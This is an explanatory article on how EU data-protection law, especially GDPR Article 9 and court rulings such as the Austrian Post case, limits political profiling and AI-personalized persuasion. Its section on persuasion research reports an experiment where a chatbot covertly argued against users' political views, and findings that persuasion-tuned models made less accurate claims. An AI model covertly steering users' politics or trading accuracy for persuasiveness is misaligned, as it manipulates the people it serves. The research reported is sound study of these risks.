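# Legal limits on profiling political opinion and personalized AI persuasion

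## Political profiling and personalized AI persuasion: the basic terms

Political profiling means using personal data to infer a person's political opinions. Campaigns use the results to decide whom to contact and what to tell them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a different message for each recipient or argue with each one in conversation. Data-protection law restricts the handling of data about people's political views, most strictly in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. How far those restrictions can limit AI persuasion depends partly on the law and partly on how much a campaign gains by tailoring a message to its reader.

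In an invented example, a center-right campaign buys a file on local residents before a city election. The file includes the name, address and magazine subscriptions of Anna, a 34-year-old tenant, and the campaign adds that she signed a petition for a rent cap. Software compares her record with those of people whose party preference the campaign knows, and estimates an 80% chance that she leans toward the Greens. The campaign gives a language model her record and the estimate and tells it to write her an email. The email opens with rents, praises the candidate's work on cycle lanes and names the party only in the last line.

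Article 4 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines most of the terms needed for this case. Personal data are "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Everything in Anna's record meets that definition, and so would a record under a customer number if the campaign could trace the number back to her. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The definition's examples include health, interests and behavior but not politics, though the words "in particular" show that the list is not exhaustive.

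The 80% estimate is an inference, a conclusion about Anna drawn from other data. Article 4 does not define inference among its 26 terms, so courts have had to work out how the law treats inferences. The campaign is the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for that use. A firm that only runs the language model on the campaign's instructions is a processor. The GDPR also covers controllers and processors outside the EU if they offer services to people in the Union or monitor their behavior there.

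### The ban on using political opinions

Political opinions belong to the special categories of data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. Article 9(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* prohibits the processing of personal data "revealing" political opinions. The same ban covers racial or ethnic origin, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Processing means almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining and erasing them. A campaign therefore needs an exception before it can process data of this kind. Article 9 covers the estimate about Anna only if a guess counts as "revealing" an opinion, a question on which courts have ruled.

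Article 9(2) contains ten exceptions, several of them for employment, medicine, courts and archives. Four matter for political persuasion:

- A person may give explicit consent, a clear statement agreeing to one or more stated uses of the data.
- A party, or another non-profit body with a political aim, may process data about its members, former members and regular contacts, provided that it has safeguards and does not disclose the data outside the body without their consent.
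- The ban does not apply to data that the person has "manifestly made public".
- EU or national law may allow processing that is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, if that law is proportionate and contains specific safeguards.

None of the four fits Anna's case well. She has agreed to nothing and has no contact with the party. Her signature on the petition may be public, but it shows her view on rents, while the campaign wants to use a guess about her vote. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, issued a strict statement on political campaigns. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, campaigns will need explicit consent in most cases, and duties of transparency, lawfulness and a specified purpose still apply to information that people have put on social media.

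Even consent may not lift the ban, because Article 9 lets member states decide that it cannot. Spain has done so in part. Polo Roca (2019), in *Protección de datos e elaboración de perfís*, cites the Spanish rule that consent alone is not enough where the main purpose of the processing is to identify someone's ideology.

The public-interest exception leaves parties the most room, because of Recital 56. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation but are not binding. Under Recital 56, if the working of a country's democracy "requires that political parties compile personal data on people's political opinions" during electoral activities, the country may permit this for reasons of public interest, with appropriate safeguards (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). So the EU's legislators expected some parties to keep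 files on what voters think, and did not regard this as an abuse in itself.

The wording is still narrow. It concerns elections and mentions only parties, so a consultancy or a chatbot company would have trouble relying on it for its own purposes. It also refers to what the democratic system requires, which is a stricter test than what a campaign manager would find useful. Even if a campaign did find an exception, under Recital 60 it should, as the controller, tell Anna that it is profiling her and what the consequences are.

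Some of this text may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The member states announced their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not always count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments rejected this change but would allow sensitive data to be used to train AI models, under new safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and Article 9 keeps its 2016 wording until the institutions agree.

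A Council of the EU working paper from earlier in the negotiations distinguishes two proposals. The first would add an exception, Article 9(2)(k), to the ban on processing special category data. The second would let companies develop and operate AI systems on the ground of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. The activist Max Schrems, who founded the privacy group noyb, called the second proposal a "digital expropriation" in noyb's statement *AI* (2026), saying it would let companies use almost any personal data they hold. If that reading is right, companies could use ordinary data such as Anna's magazine subscriptions, but they would still need a separate exception to use her political opinions.

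### Targeting, tailoring and adaptation

Targeting is choosing who receives a message. The campaign might send the same leaflet about rents to every tenant under forty. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, Vote Leave gave personal data to the firm AggregateIQ, which used them to build "lookalike audiences" on Facebook, groups of users who resemble the people on an existing list. Britain's data-protection authority, the ICO (2020), described the arrangement in its final letter to Parliament on political uses of data. Targeting individuals in this way requires data about them, but the campaign can target by place or context without knowing anything about Anna, by putting a leaflet through every door in her street or buying space beside a newspaper article on housing.

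Tailoring is changing what a message says to fit a profile of the recipient. A candidate emails Anna about rents and cycle lanes, but emails her neighbor, whom the software classifies as a conservative homeowner, about property tax. The profile has to exist before the model starts writing.

Adaptation means changing what one says in response to what the other person has just said. Suppose Anna tells the chatbot on the campaign's website that she distrusts the candidate because he voted against night buses, and the chatbot responds by discussing night buses. It needs no stored profile to do this, because Anna has just supplied the information. A chatbot that keeps notes on past conversations can combine adaptation with tailoring, because it starts the next conversation with her concern about night buses already on record.

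The term "microtargeting" covers both targeting and tailoring when a campaign uses people's data to aim at narrow groups or individuals. It does not cover adaptation. This distinction matters in practice because a regulator who deletes the campaign's files ends its tailoring and much of its targeting, but the chatbot can still adapt to what Anna types. Her remarks are themselves personal data if the operator can identify her.

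### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers use randomized experiments to measure how much tailoring a message to someone's profile affects its persuasiveness. Suppose an experiment tests agreement with the statement "The city should build homes on the old airfield" and randomly assigns 3,000 participants to three groups of 1,000. The control group reads nothing about the airfield, the second group reads the same generic message in favor of building, and the third reads messages that a language model has tailored to each person's profile. Everyone then rates their agreement with the statement from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their average ratings beyond what chance would produce comes from what they read.

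Say the control group averages 50, the generic group 55 and the tailored group 55.5. The total effect of a message is the distance from the control group, so the generic message moved opinion by 5 points and the tailored one by 5.5. The personalization effect is the distance between the two messages:

5.5 − 5 = 0.5 points

If an AI with access to personal data shifts opinion by 5.5 points, but would shift it by 5 points without the data, the data adds half a point. That half point is the relevant quantity for data-protection law, because it is all that removing the profile would eliminate. A newspaper could truthfully report that an AI with access to personal data shifted opinion by 5.5 points, but readers could infer very little about the value of the data from that figure.

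Comparing a tailored message with a generic one is fair only if the two are equally good in other respects. If a stronger model writes the tailored version, or if the comparison group reads messages meant for somebody else's profile, the gap between the groups will reflect more than the benefit of tailoring.

Small effects are also hard to see. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a measure of how widely the answers spread around their average. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of 1,000 is then

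1.96 × √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points

in either direction, and half a point disappears in the noise. It would take about 30,000 people per group to bring the margin down to 0.4. Researchers can manage with fewer if they also ask for opinions beforehand and adjust for them. Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations, and on that measure the generic message's 5 points come to 0.2.

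Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this design in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with several statements on an issue, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. The researchers measured the total effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In some conditions they gave the model information about the participant, such as their initial rating and stated reasons for it, and this added 0.43 points to the effect on average.

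In a conversation, however, the chatbot without personalization still adapts, because it reads Anna's objection and answers it even though it knows nothing about her in advance. The personalization effect in such an experiment is therefore what a profile adds to that adaptation, so a small effect does not mean that answering people individually has little value.

### The Cambridge Analytica affair

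Political profiling became a public issue in March 2018, when newspapers reported that the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came through an app built by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. Some 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, which also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, according to *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), a post on the law blog Byte Back. The post describes the US Federal Trade Commission's ruling that the company's methods were deceptive. Cambridge Analytica advertised "psychographics", which meant predicting personality traits from such data and matching advertisements to them. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that the company had combined the Facebook data with purchased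 records on millions of US voters, that it worked mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and that its own staff worried about their leaders' public claims of influence. The ICO found no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries. Company executives later conceded that they had never used psychographics in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Kogan said that the profiles had never been good, according to AEI's *Cambridge Analytica a redux*. There was also little published evidence that matching advertisements to personality worked. The main study discussed in BloombergQuint's *The Shaky Science Behind Cambridge Analytica's Psychographics* (2018) counted clicks on advertisements, not votes, and extroverts were only a little more likely than others to click on the version meant for them. Facebook paid the ICO a penalty of £500,000, and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections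 was prosecuted for disobeying an enforcement notice and fined £18,000.

European officials objected to how the company had obtained its data, regardless of whether its methods worked. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Union data protection law* (2018) accepts tailoring messages to audiences as "a constant practice" of political parties, but treats microtargeting based on unlawfully processed data as "of a different nature".

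Campaign professionals raised the more practical problem that somebody still had to write an advertisement to suit each profile. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told Euronews (2018) that psychographic data were "only as good as the creative you're able to generate". In 2016 no campaign could have paid people to write ten thousand versions of an email, but a language model can produce them in an afternoon. The failings of Cambridge Analytica are therefore weak evidence about what personalized persuasion can achieve now.

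## Three views on whether limits on political data can help

Language models can now write a separate message for every voter, so campaigns mainly lack information about the voters. Privacy advocates and data-protection authorities want to keep campaigns from getting that information. Experiments on AI persuasion suggest that chatbots persuade well without a profile, and that regulators should therefore watch what chatbots say instead. Free-speech advocates, some scholars of campaigning and some European officials object that limits on political data mainly hurt ordinary parties and candidates.

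### The case for denying the profile

In March 2023 noyb filed complaints against six German parties over their Facebook advertisements in the 2021 federal election. noyb did not object to political advertising on Facebook as such. It objected that Facebook had evaluated users' political views in the background and that the parties had chosen recipients on that basis. Microtargeting, noyb later wrote, is "only possible because online platforms create extensive user profiles". The argument that noyb shares with several European regulators has five steps:

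1. To fit a message to a particular person, a persuader has to know something about her opinions, interests or weaknesses.
2. Campaigns get this knowledge from profiles that platforms and data brokers compile, often without her knowledge.
3. A campaign with such a profile can manipulate her, by pressing on whatever is likeliest to move her and by making promises that other voters never see.
4. The GDPR forbids the use of the political part of the profile, apart from a few narrow exceptions.
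5. Regulators who enforce that ban therefore disarm personalized persuasion, whether a person or a language model writes the messages.

The European Data Protection Board says in its *Statement 2/2019 on the use of personal data* (2019) that predictive tools classify people's personality, mood and "other points of leverage", allowing assumptions about their political views. The Board considers this a risk to privacy, to trust in elections and to people's ability to think freely.

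The most concrete example of manipulation noyb gave was its report that some German parties showed different groups of voters advertisements with opposing messages. A party might promise Anna a rent cap and promise her landlord never to introduce one. If both promises appeared on posters, the party would have to explain itself, but in private messages neither reader learns what the other was told. noyb predicted in its complaints that voters would form expectations no government could meet, and that society would become more polarized.

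Spain's Ombudsman, a public official who defends citizens' rights, applied a similar argument to AI as early as 2019, when asking the constitutional court to strike down a new law that let parties collect people's political opinions. The court did so. The Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 76/2019* (2019) summarizes the Ombudsman's argument that mass data processing and artificial intelligence make it possible to change or divert voters' will without their knowing. The same court had held in 1999 that a message could do this only in very extreme cases, since voting is a private decision and the law protects its freedom. The Ombudsman answered that technology had changed so much in two decades that legislators now had to protect the vote actively. The appeal came more than three years before ChatGPT, so the argument was a prediction.

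A ban that covered only political labels would be easy to get around. noyb found that some parties had turned to "proxy targeting" before the 2025 German election. They selected people interested in bands that are popular on the right, instead of people whom Facebook classed as right-wing. *Online targeting for political advertising* (2022), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises EU legislators on data protection, had already recommended a full ban on political microtargeting, including messages that reach small groups because of interests their online behavior may reveal. That would cover a taste in music. Max Schrems also favors a ban. When Berlin's data-protection authority reprimanded four of the parties in 2026, he told noyb's readers that it was unfortunate the authority had not directly prohibited the practice.

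The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a persuader must know the person beforehand, since a chatbot can adapt to what she says. Privacy advocates can reply that her remarks about politics are also political opinion data, so the ban should cover the conversation itself.

### Harm even if no vote changes

Some supporters of strict limits do not think the case for them depends on how well personalized messages work. "The main question is not advertisement effectiveness, but fair elections," Paul Tang, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told the Financial Times (Powell, 2022, *EU faces challenge over political advertising ban*). Tang was concerned about manipulation, but he also wanted all voters to have equal access to information, which secret messages undermine even when they persuade nobody.

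The lawyers and digital-rights groups who had urged the Spanish Ombudsman to sue went further. Their joint statement, PDLI's *El Defensor del Pueblo recurre ante el Tribunal Constitucional la norma* (2019), reverses the reasoning of Recital 56: a democracy works well, the groups held, only if parties do not compile people's political opinions. After the court's ruling the Spanish consumer association FACUA (2019) welcomed it for preventing any census of citizens by ideology. Their objection is to the list itself:

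1. People are entitled to decide who learns their political opinions.
2. Anyone who compiles a file of those opinions, or works them out from other data, takes that decision away from them.
3. People who expect others to keep such files become less willing to say what they think, sign petitions or join groups.
4. Both harms can occur before a campaign sends a single message.
5. Limits on compiling political opinions are therefore justified even if personalized messages never change a vote.

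The Ombudsman's appeal supports the first two steps. The Spanish constitution gives people a right not to disclose their ideology, and the Ombudsman argued that combining data from many sources can reveal it anyway. Parties could also use an opinion for a purpose quite different from the person's reason for voicing it, as the campaign did with Anna's petition signature.

The government's lawyer told the Tribunal Constitucional that the law required no citizen to state a political opinion. That is true, but it is a weak answer to a complaint about inference, because software may be able to estimate Anna's party preference without her stating it.

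The claim about self-censorship is empirical. The EDPS (2018) wrote in an opinion on online manipulation that unavoidable surveillance by companies and governments has a "chilling effect" on how freely people express themselves and form relationships, including in civic life. This effect depends on people knowing or suspecting that they are being watched, so a file that nobody suspects will not deter anyone, though publicity about such files might. If Anna had known where her signature would end up, she might not have signed. But she loses control over her opinions whether or not she finds out.

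This argument justifies a ban on political files, but it gives no reason to expect the ban to restrain AI persuasion. It doesn't apply to a highly persuasive chatbot that keeps no record of anyone's politics.

### The case that the limits aim at the wrong thing

In their experiments with British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several possible sources of a chatbot's persuasive power. Post-training and prompting mattered more than personalization or the size of the model. Post-training is further training that a developer gives a model after it has learned from general text, in this case to make it more persuasive, and prompting means giving it written instructions on how to argue. Both worked by getting more out of a model's ability to find information quickly and use it strategically. Applied to data-protection law, the findings support this argument:

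1. A chatbot changes minds mainly by supplying a large amount of relevant information and argument.
2. Developers can strengthen this ability through post-training and prompting, and neither requires data about the person whom the chatbot will address.
3. Information about that person adds comparatively little.
4. A law that removes the information therefore leaves most of the persuasive power in place, and regulators would do better to supervise what chatbots say.

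Suppose a company wants the public to support building on the old airfield. It can train a model to make the best possible case and use that case with everyone. Anna and her conservative neighbor hear many of the same facts about housing, and the company needs no file on either of them.

A field experiment suggests something similar. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This changed opinions very little over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation changed them much more. Velez and colleagues argue that users notice the effective kind of persuasion, which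 makes it easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

The experiment does not show that political data are useless to a persuader. Velez and colleagues asked participants for their views beforehand, and both the quiet and the open chatbot argued against whatever position the participant held. A company that wanted to push everyone in one direction would not need that information. The researchers also note that AI might still influence people through microtargeting, although they judge from existing research that its effects are similarly modest.

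As a remedy, they propose independent audits of chatbots' answers. If a company secretly instructs its chatbot to persuade, the effects will show in the answers, so outsiders can send it the same prompts over time and check whether the answers become more politicized. Steering users generally left or right would change answers on many topics, giving auditors more evidence to find. Velez and colleagues also point to a commercial deterrent. Participants who had the quietly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

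Auditing is harder if the chatbot remembers its users. An auditor with a new account sees what the chatbot tells a stranger, which may differ from what it tells Anna after months of conversation about rents and cycle lanes. The auditor would need test accounts with varied political histories to detect such differences. Limits on stored political data would make auditing easier, so a regulator could reasonably want both audits and limits.

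Another possible remedy is a legal duty of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that where post-training and prompting made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. Unlike a limit on profiles, a duty of accuracy would therefore affect the methods that contribute most to persuasion. But models could still persuade people with true but one-sided information, and someone would have to decide which political claims are false.

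### The case that the limits burden legitimate politics

Even the European Data Protection Board accepts that engaging with voters is "inherent to the democratic process". Defenders of targeting start from the same point and conclude that strict limits do more harm than good:

1. Parties in a democracy have to find voters, learn what they want and get their supporters to the polls.
2. Targeting with data is the cheapest way for newcomers and small groups to do this.
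3. Choosing whom to address, and learning enough about them to decide what to say, is part of free speech and free association.
4. Rich campaigns and covert operators can reach people by other means if the law restricts targeting.
5. The limits therefore fall hardest on lawful speakers with little money and barely affect the actors who worry regulators most.

Lawyers for the Spanish government argued before the Tribunal Constitucional that parties have a legitimate aim in learning voters' opinions during elections and planning their strategy accordingly, since parties guarantee political pluralism. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, opposed a complete ban on microtargeting for a similar reason. Parties "need the online space", she said in the interview that Powell reported, and she thought stricter transparency would be enough.

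In *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion*, the American political communication scholar Kreiss (2017) argued that critics of microtargeting judge it against an idealized picture of democracy, in which independent citizens calmly weigh the general interest. On this account, real voters act largely as members of groups, and campaigns remind them which side they are on. Kreiss cites research showing that American campaigns find it hard to persuade people, partly because they lack reliable data on voters who could go either way. They use microtargeting mostly to turn existing supporters into volunteers, donors and voters, which Kreiss argues strengthens the competing factions that democratic politics needs. This is a good answer to the fears that followed Cambridge Analytica, but Kreiss was writing in 2017 about advertisements. A chatbot that can argue at length with an opponent's supporters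 may change what campaigns can do.

Baiocco (2021), in *The Truth About "Microtargeting" and Political Speech*, written for the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that campaigns against restrictions on political speech, argues that limits on targeting would hurt challengers with little money. Incumbents and celebrities are already well known, and wealthy candidates can afford to advertise to everyone, but a challenger has to spend a small budget on the people most likely to listen. If platforms could no longer offer targeting tools, well-funded campaigns would still use their own voter files and models. Baiocco also denies that targeted advertisements escape rebuttal, since anyone who sees one can take a screenshot and post a reply. That works for an advertisement that thousands of people receive, but less well when a language model has written ten thousand different emails, because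 the public learns little about the rest from seeing one.

The EU's Political Advertising Regulation, which took effect in October 2025, is a partial test of such limits. It restricts the use of personal data to target political advertisements online. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU. Who Targets Me, an organization that studies online political advertising, thinks the limits on profiling drove Meta out. Its *Meta and Google’s Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025) suggests that Meta could not guarantee that its targeting was free of special category data, and did not want to ask a few hundred million users for explicit permission. A local candidate who once reached interested voters with a few hundred euros of advertising must now compete for attention in the platforms' ordinary feeds. The organization would have preferred a narrower law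 based on transparency and user controls.

Kész (2025), in *Gloomy times ahead for European political advertising*, expected the changes to favor actors with opaque funding and foreign ties, who would go on using their own databases, AI tools and influencers. Candidates and advocacy groups would have to buy traditional advertising, which is more expensive and less efficient. But Kész also blamed the regulation's disclosure and record-keeping duties for the companies' departure, so it is hard to say how much of the damage comes from limits on data.

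Small campaigns may not need political opinion data. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) reports that advertisers in more than 113 elections most often targeted Meta advertisements by a single criterion, usually location. In the median election, only about 7% of the advertising budget went on advertisements with three or more criteria. The article defends targeting because it helps parties of pensioners, animal-rights campaigners and regional movements reach their voters, and lets a mayoral candidate reach only her own city. The mayoral candidate needs to know where people live, which Article 9 does not restrict, although broader rules on targeting may. A party for pensioners could select people by age. Article 9 is a heavier burden on a small party whose supporters share a set of opinions and little else.

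The free speech argument against such limits applies regardless of who gains or loses. In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech, especially political speech, against government restriction. Bambauer, in *Is data speech?*, argued that privacy laws rest on the mistaken assumption that collecting data is not speech. If it is speech, a ban on compiling voters' opinions needs the kind of justification that courts demand for a restriction on speech. Baiocco adds an argument from freedom of association, since canvassers and senders of direct mail have always concentrated on likely supporters. The same objection would threaten a duty of accuracy for chatbots, because in Baiocco's reading of the Supreme Court, false statements in political debate do not justify suppressing that debate.

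*Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment* argues that critics of privacy rules wrongly equate them with speech rules. It also argues that American courts have never applied heightened scrutiny to many restrictions on information in commercial settings, and that ordinary legal doctrine is enough to uphold consumer privacy laws. This defense is strong for rules on shops and data brokers but weaker for rules on campaigns, which use the data for the kind of speech that the First Amendment protects most.

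### The questions that divide them

A person could think that profiles add little to persuasion and still want to ban them because of the harm in compiling them. Disagreement about what the limits can achieve comes down to five questions:

- **Does the law protect inferences?** If Article 9 covers only opinions that people have stated, a campaign may use its 80% estimate about Anna, and denying it the profile becomes nearly impossible. The European Data Protection Board takes the stricter position that a campaign cannot justify using inferred opinions by pointing to what a person has made public.
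- **What do constitutions permit?** The Spanish Ombudsman argued that the constitution required stronger limits on parties, while Bambauer's argument would make such limits suspect in the United States.
- **Do the rules cover conversations?** If the rules apply to what Anna types as well as to stored profiles, they reach a form of persuasion that needs no file.
- **Does anyone enforce the law?** The Berlin authority took more than three years to decide noyb's complaints, and Germany held another federal election in the meantime.
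- **How much does personalization add?** The smaller the personalization effect, the more the case for the limits rests on the harm of compiling people's politics.

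## Whether a guess about someone's politics is protected data

The EU's highest court has read Article 9 broadly enough to cover many guesses like the one in the invented example, where a campaign estimates an 80% chance that Anna leans toward the Greens. The campaign never asked Anna how she votes, so it could argue that a guess does not "reveal" an opinion in the sense of Article 9, especially if the guess is wrong. Austria's postal service made much the same argument about its files on millions of Austrians, and lost.

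### How software infers political views

Most methods work by comparison. The software starts with people who have told a pollster or a website how they vote, and looks for features that are more common among one party's supporters. It gives each feature a weight. For a new person it adds up the weights and turns the total, s, into a probability, often with the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If 30% of the city's residents support the Greens, the starting total is −0.85. Anna's tenancy adds 0.40, her cycling magazine 0.90 and the rent-cap petition 0.95. The total is then 1.40, which the formula converts to an 80% probability that she supports the Greens. Any one of the three facts alone would have put the probability at about 50% or lower.

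Facebook likes suit this method because there are so many of them. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. Given a random Democrat and a random Republican, its model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Labeling one person at a time is harder, and so is choosing among six or seven parties instead of two.

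Location data can also support a guess about someone's politics. An address links a person to the election results of her neighborhood, and a phone's movements can show that she attended a rally or goes to a particular church.

A language model doesn't need a comparison group, because it has already learned from its training text which remarks tend to go with which kinds of people. The operator only has to give it someone's writing and ask for a guess. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Memorization* on Reddit users' comments, asking for traits such as age, income, occupation and place of residence. The first guess by OpenAI's GPT-4 was right in about 85% of cases. One writer had complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne, and the model named the city. Software that strips names and places from text gave only limited protection,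 because it left clues like this in.

That experiment did not test party preference, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the 85% is a poor guide to how well a current model guesses votes. The experiment does show that people reveal facts about themselves without stating them. A chat history offers more material than a few comments, because people tell a chatbot about their rent, work and worries, and sometimes say whom they support.

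### How often a good tool is wrong

Accuracy figures can mislead when most people do not support the party in question. Take 1,000 residents, of whom 300 support the Greens, and a tool that classifies 80% of supporters and 80% of everyone else correctly:

- Among the 300 supporters, it flags 240 and misses 60.
- Among the 700 others, it clears 560 and wrongly flags 140.
- It flags 380 people in all, and 240 ÷ 380 ≈ 63% of them are supporters.

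More than a third of the people on the campaign's list of Greens are therefore not Greens. The same tool does far worse for a party with 5% support. It flags 40 supporters and 190 others, so only about 17% of the people on its list support the party. The 80% in Anna's file is instead an estimate for people whose records resemble hers. If the software is well calibrated, about one in five of them will not lean toward the Greens.

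Such a list is still useful, because 63% of the people the campaign met with it would be Green supporters, compared with 30% if it knocked on doors at random. But 140 residents now have a political opinion on file that they do not hold. If the law protected only correct inferences, those 140 would have no protection, and nobody could identify them without first finding out how everyone votes.

### The rulings of the EU Court of Justice

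National courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR means, and its answers bind courts throughout the EU. Three of its judgments are relevant to inferences, though none concerned a political campaign.

The first, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), arose from a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. The head of a publicly funded organization had to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, and the country's ethics commission would publish much of the declaration online. The form did not ask about sexual orientation, but readers could infer it from the partner's name.

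The Court held that publishing such a name is processing of special category data. It reasoned that the word "revealing" naturally includes information that a reader reaches by deduction or by comparing facts. Article 9 uses that word for political opinions, ethnic origin and religion, but refers to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which might suggest that the data must be more closely linked to those subjects. The Court declined to apply a stricter test to the second group, because the legislators wanted strong protection for all the categories. Political opinions were the easier case because "revealing" applies to them directly.

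*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) dealt with weaker clues than *OT*, where the deduction was close to certain. Germany's competition authority had forbidden Facebook's owner to combine users' accounts with data on their visits to other websites and apps unless they consented. The examples of such websites given by the German court that referred the case included those of political parties. A person may visit a party's website because she supports the party, opposes it or is writing a school essay.

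The Court of Justice decided four points that matter for political profiling:

- Data on visits to such sites can fall under Article 9 if they allow someone to learn a sensitive fact about the visitor. The German court had to determine whether Facebook's data did so.
- It makes no difference whether the information is correct, or whether the company was trying to obtain sensitive information.
- If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban.
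- A person has "manifestly made public" her data only if she meant, by a clear and deliberate act, to show them to the general public. Visiting a website is not such an act. Clicking "like" or "share" counts only if she had chosen settings, with full knowledge, that opened the information to an unlimited number of people.

The second point rules out the argument that a wrong guess is legally harmless. The last point narrows an exception that data brokers might otherwise rely on. Platforms can see much online activity that is not public in this sense.

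*Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024) addressed whether data can count as health data when it only probably reveals something about a person's health. A German pharmacist sued a competitor who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon without obtaining customers' explicit consent to process their data. The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, thought that conclusions about the customer's health were too hypothetical for an order to count as health data. Someone who orders hay-fever tablets, for example, may be buying them for her husband. The judges disagreed and held that an order is health data because it links an identified customer to a medicine and its uses, even if the medicine is only probably for that customer.

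Together, the rulings make it hard for the campaign to argue that its estimate is unprotected, because they cover information that is deduced, mistaken or only probable. The Court has not said how high the probability must be. A person who buys hay-fever tablets very likely has hay fever in the household, while a person who rents her flat is only slightly more likely than average to vote Green.

### The Austrian Post case

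Austrian courts had considered a purely statistical guess before the first of these judgments. The postal company is licensed to sell addresses to advertisers, and from 2017 it added estimates of people's interest in party advertising. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2021), described how the company made them. Polling firms surveyed people anonymously about their age, education, income, place of residence and interest in election advertising. The company formed marketing groups from the demographic and residential data, and used the surveys and regional election results to calculate how likely each group's members were to want advertising from a given party. It then assigned named people to the groups and copied the scores into their records.

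A record held a person's name, address and date of birth, and could include a rating of her "affinity" to each of five parties, from "very low" to "very high". The company did not ask for her consent or base the scores on anything she had said or done. Neighbors of the same age and education would have had similar scores.

Press reports led the Austrian data-protection authority to open an investigation in January 2019. In February it ordered the company to stop using the affinities and to delete them. A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, upheld the order to stop. The court lifted the deletion order because the company had by then erased the affinities, except those it needed for litigation.

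In its appeal the company argued that each score described an anonymous marketing group and was at most a "conjecture" about any individual in it. It warned that if such scores were personal data, nobody could publish election results, because those also let a reader sort people into groups of voters. The VwGH distinguished the two because the last step of the company's method attached a presumed vote to a named person, which an election table does not do. Citing an earlier EU judgment on exam scripts, the court treated opinions and assessments of a person as personal data and held that their accuracy is irrelevant.

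The company also argued that an opinion can only "emerge" from something the person supplied herself. The German text of Article 9 uses the verb *hervorgehen*, to emerge, where the English has "revealing". Austria's Supreme Court, which hears civil cases, had already rejected this argument in April 2021, and the administrative judges adopted its reasoning. Article 9 exists partly to prevent discrimination, and people may suffer discrimination for opinions that others merely attribute to them. For example, an employer might discriminate against someone rated "very high" for a party he detests, even if the pollsters' rating is wrong.

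Even a low score is protected data, because the VwGH held that rejecting a party, or being indifferent to all of them, is also a political attitude. The company had objected that only certain combinations of scores show a preference, so the same type of data might be sensitive for one person and not for another. The court considered its answer so clear that it saw no need to consult the Court of Justice. *Meta Platforms* later confirmed that the information need not be correct, and *Lindenapotheke* that a probable conclusion can be enough.

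The Supreme Court's decision came from a lawsuit by a man whom the company had classified as receptive to advertising from the far-right Freedom Party, a label he found insulting. He won an order forbidding the company to process such data about him, and he also demanded €1,000 for upset, loss of confidence and a feeling of exposure. The Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled him to the money.

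In *UI v Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023) the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself give a right to compensation. The claimant must also show that the breach caused him damage. But national courts may not refuse compensation because the damage was too slight, as Austrian case law would have allowed. A person given a wrong party label can therefore sue over distress alone if he can prove it. The likely sum is small, and few people will learn that they have been labelled, so damages are a weak deterrent unless many victims sue together.

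On October 23, 2019, the authority fined the company €18 million for using the affinities and for several related breaches, including direct marketing based on data about how often people received parcels and moved house. The court rulings abbreviate the company's name to "Ö AG", but Post & Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data* identified it at the time.

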